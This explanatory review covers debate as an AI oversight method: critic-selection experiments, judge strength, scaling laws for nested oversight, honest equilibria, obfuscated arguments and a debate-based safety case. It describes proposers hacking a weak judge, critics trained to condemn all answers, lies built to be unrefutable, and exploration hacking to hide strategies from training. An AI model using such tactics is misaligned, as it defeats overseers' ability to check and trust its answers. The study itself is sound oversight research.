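For each problem, a model writes 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In the longer format, it also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge reads every exchange and answers "yes" or "no" when asked if the solution is correct. The solution's score is the judge's probability of "yes" divided by its combined probability of "yes" and "no".

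The researchers then work backwards from the last turn. They define each solution's value as the average score it would get if the critic drew $m$ of its critiques at random and used the most damaging one. They then calculate how often a proposer would choose a correct solution if it drew $n$ solutions and kept the one with the highest value. Setting $m=1$ gives an unoptimised critic.

No actual drawing is necessary. If $N$ solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best), best-of-$n$ picks the solution with rank $r$ when every draw has rank $r$ or lower, but not every draw has a rank below $r$. The probability is

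$$P(r)=\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The critic follows the same formula with the ranking reversed.

In an example with invented scores, two solutions count the divisors of 360. One answers 6, which is wrong, and the other answers 24, which is correct. Without a critic, the judge gives the wrong solution 0.80 and the correct one 0.70. One critique of the wrong solution is about notation and lowers its score to 0.70. The other lists seven divisors and lowers it to 0.10. The two critiques of the correct solution lower its score to 0.65 and 0.55.

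With two options and two draws, the formula gives the preferred option a probability of $1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^2=\tfrac34$. Against a best-of-2 critic, the wrong solution therefore has a value of $\tfrac34(0.10)+\tfrac14(0.70)=0.25$, and the correct one has a value of $\tfrac34(0.55)+\tfrac14(0.65)=0.575$. Three times out of four, a best-of-2 proposer picks the higher-value solution.

| What the judge reads | Value of wrong solution | Value of correct solution | Proposer accuracy | Proposer's win rate |
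|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.80 | 0.70 | 25% | 78% |
| Solution and an ordinary critique | 0.40 | 0.60 | 75% | 55% |
| Solution and a best-of-2 critique | 0.25 | 0.575 | 75% | 49% |

Selecting against the judge alone does harm here, since accuracy falls below the 50% that choosing a solution at random would give. Adding a critic undoes this harm. Optimising the critic lowers the win rate further but leaves accuracy unchanged, because the correct solution was already ahead.

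Optimising the critic affects accuracy only when it changes which solution scores higher. Suppose the two critiques had left the wrong solution with scores of 0.95 and 0.35. Its average of 0.65 would beat the correct solution's 0.60. Against a best-of-2 critic, that average would fall to 0.50, and proposer accuracy would rise from 25% to 75%. A critic with a misleading attack on the correct solution could instead move the wrong solution ahead.

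### Results on code, puzzles and proofs

In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions, critiques and rebuttals, and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model, was the judge. The 28 questions came from three sets whose answers can be checked automatically. LiveCodeBench requires programs that pass hidden tests, ARC-AGI-1 requires the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another, and miniF2F-Lean requires proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in some attempts, but no more than 60%.

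| Task | Selecting against the judge alone | Adding a rebuttal | Debate compared with longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Accuracy fell | Accuracy rose | Debate did better |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Accuracy rose | Debate did better |
| miniF2F-Lean | Judge hacking | Accuracy fell | Longer thinking did better |

On LiveCodeBench and Lean, an ordinary critic lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy, undoing at least some of the damage from selecting against the judge. Optimising the critic or the rebuttal made no further detectable difference on any of the three tasks. The researchers saw the same general pattern with two other debater models, two other judges and a second set of 30 questions chosen with a looser filter.

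The last column of the table is a control for length. A debate uses more text than a solution alone, and some of its benefit could come from the extra computation. Arcadia Alignment therefore let the proposer think for as long as the longest full debate, then selected its solutions against the judge alone. On Lean, this helped more than debate did, so debate's gains there may not justify the extra computation.

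Rebuttals also had mixed results, helping on two tasks and hurting on the third. On Lean, the rebuttal raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, which looks like judge hacking by the proposer. This is plausibly because the judge could not run Lean. If the critic claims that a proof uses a theorem missing from Lean's library and the proposer insists the theorem exists, the judge has only its memory to rely on. The instructions also forbade the proposer to concede.

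### What selecting a critique actually selects

Optimising the critic did help on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions. Arcadia Alignment attributes this to counterexamples, which are inputs on which a program fails. The critic could find them only some of the time, so selection could favour the critiques that included one.

In one of these problems, a token starts at the centre of a tree with $N$ arms of $M$ points each and moves at random, painting every point it reaches. The program must calculate the average number of moves until the whole tree is painted. The proposer used the formula $NM(NM+N-1)$, which it had checked against only one sample answer. For two arms with one point each, this gives 6. The true answer is 5, because the token needs one move to reach the first point, one to return to the centre, and three more on average to reach the second point.

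In a weak critique, the critic tried this case, miscalculated the correct answer, getting 6, and decided that the formula had passed. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a strong critique, the critic tried the same case and got 4, and the judge gave the program a 0% chance. The researchers present this as a successful counterexample, and the case does expose the faulty program. But the critic got the arithmetic wrong both times, and selection favoured the mistake that made the program look worse.

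On another question, even the strongest critic found no working counterexample, and optimising the critic lowered accuracy. In the published critique, the critic tried specific inputs, reported that the program handled them, and still claimed that other inputs would break it.

### How much the null result rules out

These differences don't show in the average over all questions, which has a wide margin of error. On LiveCodeBench without rebuttals, optimising the critic had a noisy or negative effect. With rebuttals, it seemed to help when the proposer was also under heavy selection, but the confidence intervals included no effect. The researchers say their results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

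Gould et al.'s method is poorly suited to finding a small benefit. Mild selection barely changes which critique the judge reads, while strong selection makes the result noisier because it depends on a few extreme critiques. Adding an ordinary critic and a rebuttal also brought scores on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 close to the maximum, leaving little room for a better critic to improve them. More questions would help, but each one takes about 52,500 model calls and costs about $500.

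The ordinary critic is also stronger than it sounds, because a solution's value is its average score over all 50 critiques. In the divisor example, using one random critique of each solution would put the wrong solution ahead half the time, whenever the complaint about notation was drawn. Averaging both critiques always puts the correct solution ahead. In a follow-up analysis in the comments on the post, averaging accounted for most of the benefit of extra critiques. Choosing the harshest critique added little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

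The experiment also differs from real training because the researchers turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning to save money. A critic would therefore describe flaws before checking them and withdraw several, so the judge was already suspicious by the time the critic found a real one. Hidden reasoning might have made the best critiques much better than the average one.

The judge's one-word verdict seems less important, because optimising the critic or rebuttal still made little difference on LiveCodeBench when the researchers let the judge reason and sampled it eight times per exchange. These changes improved the judge's accuracy when there was no critic.

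### Why frozen critics failed at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. They support this with only one sentence, which reports that in preliminary debates a frozen critic worked no better than no critic. They give no figures and don't identify the frozen models or their instructions, so this conclusion has much less support than their main result.

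One possible explanation is how long the proposer had to adapt. Best-of-10 selection starts afresh on every question, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning can learn a trick on one problem and reuse it on thousands of others. In their post about the work, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation will eventually exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. A frozen critic paired with a frozen judge is still a fixed source. Arcadia Alignment suspects that optimising the critic may start to matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit an unoptimised one.

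That would explain why a frozen critic stops helping, but not why it would never help. The instructions may explain more, because Google DeepMind's default instructions allowed the critic to concede, and early in training it often did. A frozen critic with those instructions would have kept conceding, including on wrong solutions whose mistakes it had missed. Arcadia Alignment's instructions forbade the critic to concede, so the judge always had an objection to consider.

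The critic may also have given Google DeepMind's judge less useful information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues tested untrained critics in five pairings of models on code and logic. Debate improved the judge's classification score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's claims as something to check. Google DeepMind's judge could solve 67% of the held-out problems on its own, slightly more than the debating model could before training. If the frozen critics were no better than that model, they may have offered the judge little that it could not work out alone.

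The two proposers' scores also differed in how noisy they were. When Google DeepMind trained its proposer, each solution received only one critique. The judge voted eight times, which averaged out its own inconsistency but not differences in critique quality. Arcadia Alignment selected its proposer on an average over 50 critiques.

These differences could explain how both results are right. Arcadia Alignment has reasonable evidence that a capable, uncompromising critic helps without being optimised when the proposer is under moderate pressure. Nobody has published a test of whether such a critic still helps after long training.

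A decisive experiment would train the same proposer in four ways:

- with no critic
- with a frozen copy of the starting model as critic, under instructions never to concede
- with a critic that had already trained against another proposer and was then frozen
- with a critic that trains alongside the proposer

The critics would need weights separate from the proposer's, because learning to criticise might itself improve a shared model's solutions. All four runs would need the same judge and word limits, several repeats, and enough training for the single model to start exploiting the judge.

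If any objection is enough, the three runs with critics should end at similar accuracy. If the critic needs skill but not continued adaptation, the previously trained critic should do as well as the one still learning. If adaptation is essential, both frozen critics should help at first and then fail. Running the comparison with one critique per solution, and again with an average over many, would also show whether noise was the problem.

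### Varying the players' strength in an image game

Another experiment from 2026 varied the strength of both players precisely, in a much simpler setting without language. It adapts a game from the original 2018 debate proposal, in which a weak judge classifies an image from a few of its pixels. Here the image has 36 cells and the judge, a small neural network, sees four of them.

In consultancy, one player names what the image shows and chooses all four cells. In the simplest debate, that player chooses two cells and an opponent chooses two that make the judge doubt the claim. There are only 58,905 ways to choose four cells from 36, so a computer can work out the best moves exactly, without training the players.

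To weaken a player, the researchers had it choose at random from its $k$ best moves, a method called quantilisation. If $v_1\ge v_2\ge\dots$ are the values of its available moves, from best to worst for that player, the position is worth

$$V_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_i$$

If the available moves are worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, a perfect player ($k=1$) gets 0.9, a weaker one ($k=2$) averages 0.8, and a random one ($k=4$) averages 0.55. The first player always names the class with the highest expected score, no matter how weakly it chooses cells. So a first player that chooses cells at random names the class that the judge favours on average over every possible set of four cells.

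The table shows how often the first player named the correct class. The researchers had trained the judge on random cells and then left it unchanged. The altered images lack the simplest statistical differences between classes.

| Images | Random cells | Best cells, no opponent | Best cells, with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
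| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

A perfect consultant found unusual sets of cells that fooled the judge, so it did best by naming whichever class those cells supported. Adding an opponent prevented most of this damage. But even when both players had the same strength, set at the level that worked best, debate beat random cells by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. Most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's opinion over many samples, as in the follow-up to Arcadia Alignment's work.

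Making only the opponent stronger had a small effect. In the two-turn game, the first player named the correct class slightly more often on all six sets of images, but the judge's verdicts became less accurate. Similarly, in Wells and colleagues' mathematics runs, the proposer had improved while the judge had become worse.

Averaging works unusually well here because the judge can learn something about a digit from a few random cells. A few random lines of a long story would rarely answer a question about the plot, so an opponent who can choose the evidence might add much more in that setting.

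The researchers then trained the judge on the cells that the players chose, using the correct labels, and debate's advantage almost disappeared. On digits, when the judge could also see the first player's claim, that player was right about 94% of the time in consultancy and 93% to 94% of the time in two-turn debate. The judge learned mostly to believe the claim, but it gave the claim a lower score when the cells contradicted it, which was enough to make honesty the better strategy. When the judge was untrained, the opponent seems mainly to have protected it from errors that training could remove. The researchers therefore recommend training judges on the debates they will see, although a developer can do this only for questions with known answers.

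The judge's training objective also matters. In one version, the judge learned only to say whether the first player's claim was correct. Its training error fell steadily, but for ten of the 13 judges the player's accuracy dropped to about 10%, which is chance with ten classes. A judge that rejects every claim makes no mistakes if every claim is wrong, so it can do well on this objective without encouraging better claims. The researchers advise training the judge to assign a probability to each possible answer, but they don't know how to do this for open-ended questions.

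Gould et al. also tried making criticism risky by requiring the opponent to name a class at the start. When the first player's class was strong, the opponent's best choice was to name the same one. Neither player then gained anything from showing useful cells, and a judge that saw only the cells was right 58% of the time, about as often as with randomly chosen cells. Letting the opponent name its class after all four cells were visible restored the incentive to show useful evidence, and in the two-turn game the judge's accuracy rose to 88%.

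## How the effect depends on the judge and on model strength

Most of the experiments that trained debaters or selected their arguments varied the judge little or not at all. Other studies varied the judge, or the difference in ability between judge and debaters, but most of these only instructed their debaters to argue and did not train them to persuade. Those studies can't show how persuasion training affects accuracy, but they do show which judges can learn from a debate.

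### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues compared proposer-critic debate with open consultancy on 976 programming tasks and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1.

Because more than half of the solutions were correct, the researchers used macro-F1 instead of accuracy. It scores the judge separately on correct and wrong solutions and averages the two. With $TP$, $FN$, $FP$ and $TN$ defined as for the Matthews correlation coefficient,

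$$F_{\text{correct}}=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN},\qquad F_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}$$

$$\text{macro-F1}=\tfrac12\left(F_{\text{correct}}+F_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

The two judges in the earlier example are both 76% accurate, but their macro-F1 scores differ. The attentive judge has F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.61 on the two classes, for a macro-F1 of 0.72. The credulous judge has 0.86 and 0.17, for a macro-F1 of 0.52.

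The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how many points (hundredths) of macro-F1 debate added over open consultancy, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
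| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

The first gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the judge did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, and the gain fell to 7.3 points.

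Macro-F1 can also exaggerate debate's lead, because consultancy makes judges approve more solutions, and approving more lowers the score even of a judge that guesses at random. After a reader raised this, the researchers recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. The three gains were still 13 to 14 points. In the notation from Wells and colleagues' experiment, $c-m$ rose by 26 to 29 points, which should make the judge's verdicts considerably more useful as a training reward.

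Debate tended to help when the critic could classify solutions better than a judge who saw the solution alone. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic had almost no such advantage. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain where debate helped. It was 13 points for the smaller Qwen pairing, which gained nothing, and 9 points for the larger one, which gained a lot.

The judges in those two pairings also checked less when they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge worked something out for itself in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. In the other debates, it mostly summarised what the critic had claimed. The three judges that benefited did their own checking in at least 91% of debates.

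Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model barely changed the score in debate but raised it from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could already find most of the errors the critic would have pointed out.

A judge that performs about as well as its critic is vulnerable if the critic stops being honest. Elasky and colleagues used untrained critics that were free to approve good solutions, but the critic that Wells and colleagues trained learned to condemn them all. A large gain from an untrained critic therefore may not last once the critic is trained.

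Five pairings are also too few to establish the rule about critics and judges. Even if the critic's advantage had no effect on the result, the three pairings with the largest advantage would be the three that showed gains one time in ten by chance, and the researchers had considered other predictors that failed. The judge's checking and the critic's advantage both disappeared in the same two pairings, so their effects can't be separated. Elasky and colleagues call the rule a hypothesis.

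In later runs on competition mathematics, the gpt-oss pairing did better with debate than with consultancy, although it had not on code. But the judge scored 0.746 with the full debate and 0.750 with only the solution. Debate did better because the proposer's defence of its own solution had made the judge worse in consultancy, not because the critic had improved the judge's accuracy.

### People and models as judges

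The human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* improved with debate but not with consultancy. Carro and colleagues asked each person to choose between two statements, then to choose again after a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or a consultancy with one copy. For example, a person who thought supersonic airliners had never existed might wrongly believe that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market.

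| Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions, including group discussions. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people were in the debate condition and about 80 in consultancy. The improvement in debate was significant, but the final accuracy was only 53 correct answers out of 92. Guessing would give 46 on average and could easily give 53. The final difference between the two formats, about 9 points, has a standard error of nearly 8. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct.

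Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned anything beyond the statement under debate. After the debate about policy, for instance, they might ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy on these questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance.

People who were more confident after a debate were more often correct. In a pooled sample that included people who went on to a group discussion, 61% of individual verdicts after the debate were correct. Among verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, 75% were correct, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident. A developer could train a debater on only these confident verdicts, but that would reward the debater for making the judge feel certain.

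The results for model judges varied widely. These models received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

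Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, was well above chance before it read the two arguments, but its accuracy then fell to chance. Its answers seem to have depended on the arguments, which it couldn't tell apart, rather than on its prior knowledge. Two other small open models also became less accurate, though not significantly.

The researchers suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debater and the small models were too far from it. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the result for GPT-5.2, which improved even though it is newer than Claude Sonnet 4 and presumably closer to the debater. It also doesn't easily explain the results for the human judges, who were non-experts and probably the furthest from the debater on these topics.

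Their other explanation, that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, fits the results better. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the stronger models had little to learn, while the people had a lot. This explanation also fits the large gains on hidden-text tasks.

The researchers also instructed some model judges to hold a false general view of the topic, to imitate people with mistaken beliefs. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy as a judge from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. The researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned view and to revise it if given good reasons, so these figures may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions more than how well it judged the debate.

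### A fitted curve for judges and debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) compared many more models in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They gave 13 models the roles of debater and judge and measured how performance in each role changed with general ability, using Chatbot Arena ratings that ranged from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o. The debates lasted three rounds and covered 20 questions from each of four datasets.

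The judge wins if it picks the correct answer; otherwise the debaters win. Each model gets one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, and the judge's predicted accuracy depends on the difference between its rating and the debaters'. The debater rating measures how often the judge is wrong, not how often one debater beats another.

The researchers then fitted a curve relating the rating $E$ in a role to general ability $g$:

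$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

A model with general ability below $g_1$ is too weak to play the role, and a model above $g_2$ gains no more skill from being stronger. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill. The researchers used a straight line where the data showed no plateau.

Stronger judges were usually more accurate, but the debaters' strength had little effect on accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the dataset of common falsehoods, the judges' line rose and the debaters' line was nearly flat. Results were similar on stories and formal logic, while both lines were mostly flat on questions about Wikipedia articles. Engels and colleagues consider the debater result promising because more capable debaters did not overwhelm the judge. But it also fails to reproduce the 2024 finding that stronger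 debaters make judges more accurate, which would have appeared here as a falling debater line. With only 20 questions per dataset, the study could have missed a modest trend in either direction.

The researchers used the fitted lines to estimate what happens when the debaters are 400 points stronger than the judge. They considered "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model judges a slightly stronger one, which judges a stronger one still. Every stage must succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the stages' rates. If each of two stages succeeds 80% of the time, both succeed 64% of the time.

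With the best number of stages, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for finding a hidden enemy in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for detecting sabotaged code and 9.4% for stopping a simulated AI from escaping. Debate's rate is only 1.7 points above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, whereas random play almost never wins the other three games.

If the debaters' line were exactly flat, adding stages could not help. The first judge would find debaters equally hard to judge whatever their general ability, and every later stage would add another chance to fail. The estimate also goes well beyond the data, since the strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart and the calculation assumes that neither line levels off outside that range.

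### Why a trend across weaker models may not continue

Experiments that did optimise their debaters cover a narrow range of judges and abilities.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | Debaters' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4-Turbo, arguments selected | Similar models, and people | Could read the story |
| Arnesen and colleagues (2024) | Llama3-8B, trained | GPT-4-Turbo | Could read the story |
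| Wells and colleagues (2026) | Qwen3-30B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B or the same Qwen model | Better at mathematics with the Llama judge, none at the start with the Qwen judge |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash class, trained | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | None before training, by share of problems solved |
| Gould and colleagues (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, arguments selected | Qwen3.6-35B | Stronger model |

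Only the training runs with Wells and colleagues' Llama judge and Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge came close to pairing strong reasoners with a much weaker judge. In both, the judge's verdicts got worse even as the proposer improved. The two experiments in which accuracy rose with persuasiveness used a hidden story, which contains limited evidence.

A simple example shows how a trend could reverse. Suppose that the correct side gains one Elo point for every point of general ability until debaters reach 1300, when they can already find all the decisive evidence. The incorrect side gains only half a point, but keeps improving because it can always find new ways to mislead the judge. If the correct side leads by 100 points at 1100, judge accuracy changes as follows:

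| Debaters' general ability | Correct side's lead | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 100 | 64% |
| 1300 | 200 | 76% |
| 1500 | 100 | 64% |
| 1700 | 0 | 50% |

An experiment with debaters rated between 1100 and 1300 would show only the rise. The numbers are invented, and stronger debaters might instead keep getting better at exposing each other's tricks. But a straight line fitted to the first two rows would be the same in either case.

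Separating the effect of the debater's strength from that of the judge would require training debaters of several sizes against the same judge. Wells and colleagues instead trained debaters of one size against two judges, and the stronger judge's accuracy fell more slowly.

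## Whether the contrast is evidence of an honest equilibrium

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 for supervising systems far more capable than their judges, so they needed a reason to expect truth to win however skilled the debaters became. A trend that holds only for the models tested so far would not be enough. Their central claim was that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They hoped that, if this was true, training models against each other would lead to a stable state in which both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treated the claim as an empirical question for each setting. Most of the contrast between debate and consultancy could appear even if persuasion training did not make models more honest, so the contrast is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems.

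### What an honest equilibrium requires

A strategy in debate is a complete plan: which answer to defend on every question, and how to reply to anything the opponent might write. Let $v(a,b)$ be the probability that the first debater wins when it uses strategy $a$ and its opponent uses $b$. The pair $(a^*,b^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every other strategy $a$ or $b$,

$$v(a,b^*)\le v(a^*,b^*)\le v(a^*,b)$$

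The left-hand inequality means the first debater can't win more often by changing its strategy. The right-hand one means the opponent can't make the first debater win less often by changing its own strategy. The equilibrium is honest if both debaters argue honestly.

If the rules treat both debaters alike, two debaters with the same honest strategy $h$ each win half the time. Honesty is then stable only if no dishonest strategy $\ell$ does better than that against it:

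$$\max_{\ell}\,v(\ell,h)\le\tfrac12$$

The maximum covers every possible way of lying, including ways no model has tried, but an experiment measures only how well its own debaters' lies work.

If some lie does exactly as well as honesty, the game can have a dishonest equilibrium too. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a forum post, points out that if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, a human judge can't tell the two equilibria apart. Irving and colleagues also worried that training might cycle between honesty and lying. Both debaters could learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. A debater that started lying again would then win.

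One of their examples, here with small numbers, shows why lying might be harder. Suppose Alice says there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks how many are below 500 and how many are above. The true counts are 95 and 73, but Alice's must add up to 170, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice splits that range in half and gives a count for each half. After at most ten splits, they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no false count to pick.

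In complexity theory terms, perfectly played debates can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy. They also compare debate to Go, where a novice can count the score after a game between experts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which presents an early formal model of debate, notes that few problems naturally take the form of such a game.

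The handwritten-digit experiment in "AI safety via debate" came closer to testing for an equilibrium than most later experiments. Two players revealed six pixels of a digit to a judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The researchers approximated the best moves with a search algorithm instead of training the players, and they counted the liar as winning if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. The honest player won on 88.9% of images, while the judge was only 59.4% accurate when shown random pixels. When the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance, the honest player won on 74.4% of images.

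On the other 11% of images, some lie succeeded. These lies tended to claim that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. The researchers think this happened because players could show only bright pixels, so an honest player couldn't disprove an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright. A player free to choose its side would have done better by lying about those images, even though honesty won on average.

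### Obfuscated arguments

Human debaters soon exposed a more serious problem. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and had no solution to it.

Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows Bob that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. She is wrong about one range, but neither debater knows which. If Bob picks a range at random, he has a one-in-ten chance of being right, and Alice can then split that range the same way. After three splits, the chance that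 Bob's range contains the factor is one in a thousand.

Under these rules, the lie takes little effort and neither debater can refute it, so the central claim fails. It is also risky to rely on a trend among weaker debaters, because they may not yet be able to build obfuscated arguments. The reading experiments gave liars little room to obfuscate, since all the evidence was in one story that both debaters could search.

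Researchers have had more success against liars who change their story during a debate. *Writeup*, an earlier report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), described cross-examination as a remedy. A debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate so far, ask it a question, and then hold it to the answer. Making the liar name its digit in advance served a similar purpose in the image experiment.

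### What the formal protocols assume and prove

Later theoretical work replaced free-form argument with strict rules. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that when a debater can write out its whole solution in steps that a person could check, there are rules under which an honest debater beats every possible opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. The honest debater doesn't have to do much more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs human verdicts on only a small, fixed number of steps, however long the solution is.

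Writing out an argument in full leaves no room for obfuscation, but the result can be impossibly long. To defend a large program, a debater would have to document how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may be unable to produce a full argument that people can check, even when its own reasoning is short. Splitting the problem into smaller claims would save most of this work, but natural ways of splitting it make obfuscation possible again.

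*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that allows splitting. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error and on whether she gets its direction right, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

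In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so she will probably pick a true one, and Bob's probability will be off by only 10 points. After a second split of the same kind, it will be off by about 1 point, so Alice gains very little by hiding the flaw.

Bob can also cast doubt on the subclaims of an honest Alice, so the proof requires her argument to be stable. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion must change with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so has $\rho=4$. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has $\rho=10$.

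Suppose the argument has $d$ levels of subclaims. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim in a stable argument can earn at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

on average, whatever Bob does. If she instead gives the correct answer on only a share $q$ of questions, Bob can hold her average reward to

$$\frac{q}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

with computing power comparable to hers, where $\eta$ is an error he can shrink by doing more work. A prover who is right half the time can therefore count on only about half the honest reward. The researchers also prove a result about Stackelberg equilibria, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then chooses the best reply. If the prover has stable arguments that it can defend on nearly all questions, it answers correctly almost every time in every approximate equilibrium of this kind.

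The reward for honesty may be too small to guide training in practice. With $d=3$, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 for $\rho=4$ and 1/10,000 for $\rho=10$, and random variation between debates could easily be larger than that. The proof's bound on Bob's work also includes a factor of about a billion when each split produces ten subclaims. An earlier version had an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects by changing the definition of stability.

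The persuasion experiments used neither set of rules, so these theorems don't apply to them. Such guarantees may not require competition, since *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols that need only one prover.

### What a safety case needs from training

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and they base the argument that it is safe on four claims:

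- Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium.
- Near any such equilibrium, the agent gives few wrong answers.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low after deployment.
- The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

A developer can't establish the first claim just by seeing that training has levelled off. A plateau suggests a local equilibrium, in which small changes no longer help either debater. In a global equilibrium, neither debater could do better with any other strategy, including very different ones that training never reached. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a rewarding strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For instance, a debater might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. They say nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out, and they judge the overall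 argument weak with current techniques.

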